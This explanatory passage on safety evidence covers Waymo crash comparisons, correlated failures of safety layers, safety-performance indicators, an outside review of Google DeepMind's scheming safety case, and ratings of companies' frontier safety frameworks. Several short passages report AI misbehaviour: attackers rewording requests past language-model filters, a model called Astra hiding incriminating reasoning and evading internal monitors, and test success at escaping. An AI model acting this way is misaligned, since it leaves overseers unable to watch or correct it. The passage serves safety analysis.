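Crash statistics have the same matching problem. National crash rates for human drivers include motorways, country roads and lorries, so they are a poor standard for a driverless taxi that drives on city streets.

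Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same locations, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Their peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and the mileage from figures that Waymo publishes.

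Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers in three categories: those with reported injuries, airbag deployments and suspected serious injuries. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where crashes with injuries were 96 percent less frequent (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars.

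This is good evidence about the whole system and complements AISI's test, but it doesn't show whether the detector, the weather restrictions or the fallback prevented the crashes. The comparison also matches roads and places but not weather. If a taxi company parks its cars in a storm while people keep driving, the human crash rate includes storm crashes that the taxis never risked. The comparison is still fair for judging the service, which is safer partly because it stops, but not for judging how the cars would drive in a storm.

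Deaths were too rare over 56.7 million miles to compare. The study counts only crashes, so a taxi that delays an ambulance doesn't affect the result. The researchers' employer has an interest in the outcome, but outsiders can check much of the work because the crash reports and mileage are public.

### When layers fail together

Suppose the taxi's detector misses 1 dangerous situation in 100, and a monitor that should catch its mistakes also misses 1 in 100. If the misses are independent, both fail together in 1 situation in 10,000. Suppose instead that a tenth of each layer's misses have a common cause that defeats both. These shared misses alone make both layers fail together in 1 situation in 1,000. The remaining misses, 9 in 1,000 for each layer, coincide by chance in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of situations. In total, both layers fail together in 0.00108 of situations, or about 1 in 900.

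| Share of misses with a common cause | Two layers fail together | Three layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 percent | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 900 | About 1 in 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the common cause makes all three layers miss. When a tenth of the misses have a common cause, adding a third layer makes almost no difference, and the company would do better to look for the cause.

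Companies have an incentive to assume that layers fail independently, because testing then takes far fewer trials. Showing that one layer misses fewer than 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without a miss, so a company can test two layers separately with about 600. To show directly that both fail together in fewer than 1 situation in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials of the two layers together.

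The company can run a cheaper check by collecting 1,000 situations that the detector missed and testing the monitor on them. An independent monitor would miss about 10. If a tenth of the misses were in common, the monitor would miss about 108. A monitor's score on ordinary test images doesn't show this overlap, because the detector handles nearly all of those images correctly. Even a monitor that passes this check may raise mostly false alarms, because departures are rare.

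Common causes can be hard to see on a diagram of the system. If engineers train the monitor on the same images as the detector, and those images contain no wheelchair users at night, both may fail on the same person. Mud on a shared camera has a similar effect. The San Francisco power cut triggered the cars' requests for help and also disrupted the mobile network that had to carry them. A design team can be a common cause too, if it chose the training data, the stated conditions and the tests and overlooked the same hazard each time.

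An attacker can make a language model's filters fail together by rewording a request until it passes all of them. Multiplying the filters' average miss rates then doesn't give the chance that the attack succeeds, because those averages come from requests that nobody had adapted to these filters.

Greater capability can weaken several layers at once. AISI suggests sandboxing and monitoring as additional protection against the attacks it saw, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. The system card for Astra reports an early sign of this. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to avoid detection.

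### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case connects this evidence to a decision. The taxi company's case might begin with the claim that its taxis are acceptably safe in this city under the permit's conditions. Supporting claims cover the five layers, and each has its own evidence, such as the detector's miss rates or the results of trial stops. AMLAS provides a structure for the part about the learned component. The company also needs to claim that the layers rarely fail together, which is easy to leave out.

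The evidence for some claims will go out of date once the taxis are on the road. UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, deals with this through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is no longer valid, even if nobody has been hurt.

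Suppose the company claims that its monitor detects rainfall above 6 mm an hour 99 percent of the time. Each week it could compare the cars' readings with those of nearby weather stations. If the cars missed 4 percent of the heavy rain, the company would have to repair the monitor or revise the argument, and it would learn of the problem before a crash. Another indicator could track the share of the detector's misses that the monitor also misses, which would test the claim that the two fail independently. A monthly count of lane departures becomes an indicator in this sense only once somebody states which claim it tests and what count would refute that claim.

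Indicators would also suit language models. OpenAI mistakenly assumed that its cybersecurity evaluation was sealed off. An indicator for that assumption would count connections leaving the test environment, with a threshold of zero.

The method can't test a claim that nobody wrote down, and deaths are too rare to serve as a weekly indicator.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

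In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. The argument is short:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs the stealth of a top human expert and also situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is in.
2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked sufficient stealth or awareness.
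3. It therefore can't cause severe harm by scheming.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of this argument by six people from outside the company, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The reviewers praise the argument as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. But even after reading the company's safety framework and the model's documentation, they couldn't tell whether the safety case had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only exploratory research.

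A reviewer has to judge evidence against a decision, because a few tests may be enough for a research paper and far too few for giving a model access to critical systems. In this report's terms, the published case didn't clearly describe the system or its operating conditions. It referred to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't determine whether this meant a research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. They had to supply their own definition of severe harm: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

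The reviewers then challenged step 1. If severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth, a model could fail every stealth test and still be dangerous. They give two counterexamples in which ordinary checks let through a single bad change. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code.

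The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike events were also both accidents, so they don't show that someone who meant harm could have got the change approved. CrowdStrike is still a strong example, because a model might be able to cause an outage deliberately just by making its change look like an honest mistake. To support this part of step 1, Google DeepMind asserted that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, but the reviewers found no worked examples or case studies behind the assertion.

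They also asked how long the conclusion would last. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers are working to increase the abilities that the safety case relies on the model lacking. The case should therefore specify which observations would invalidate it, much as a UL 4600 indicator does. In AISI's December test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every run and GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every run it completed, which shows how quickly such a conclusion can expire.

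### Ratings of companies' safety frameworks

A safety case for one model depends on the company's general rules about how much risk it accepts and who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rates the published rules of 12 AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It backs each score with quotations and reasons.

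Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 percent:

| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
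| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy existing practice from each other or from older industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. More important for safety cases, every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Without a stated tolerance, outsiders can't check a safety case's claim that a system is acceptably safe. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks.

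The low scores warrant some caution. Stelling and colleagues rated documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises in writing. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scoring involved judgement. They concede that such a young field would naturally score poorly against industries with decades of practice. The ratings are from 2025, and Anthropic, for one, has since rewritten its policy.

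Both this study and the review of Google DeepMind's safety case involved people from SaferAI, an organisation that promotes stricter risk management. Their findings therefore aren't fully independent, though that doesn't make either wrong.

The vagueness of these frameworks makes them harder to enforce. A California law requires large developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the framework. A company that promises to "consider" a pause is much harder to fine than one that promises to pause, so the law may encourage vagueness unless regulators also insist on specific commitments.

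### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The external reviewers name confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as risks when developers write their own safety cases.

This has happened in older industries. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, concluded that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. The review found that they had missed the fuel-system hazard that probably caused the fire.

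The objection is convincing against a safety case that the developer writes alone after deciding to release, but it is a weaker reason to do without safety cases. Google DeepMind's reviewers could challenge the premise about stealth because the company had written it down. If the company had published only test scores and a decision to deploy, the premise might have influenced that decision without outsiders being able to question it.

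Some practices make the bias less likely. The reviewers each read the case alone and noted their concerns before discussing it, so that the first opinion wouldn't sway the others. They listed ways the model could cause harm before weighing the company's list. They also built counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the system is not safe. OpenAI's dissenting report serves a similar purpose, but a colleague writes it. Outsiders have biases too, and a team that sets out to find faults will usually find some. The developer should therefore be able to respond, and in this case Google DeepMind could comment on a draft.

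Time is the harder problem. The review took about four person-months to assess one argument about one kind of risk, while Apollo had three days to test Astra. To influence a release, outside review has to start while the developer is still training the model. Critics of safety cases written just before release have asked for the same thing.
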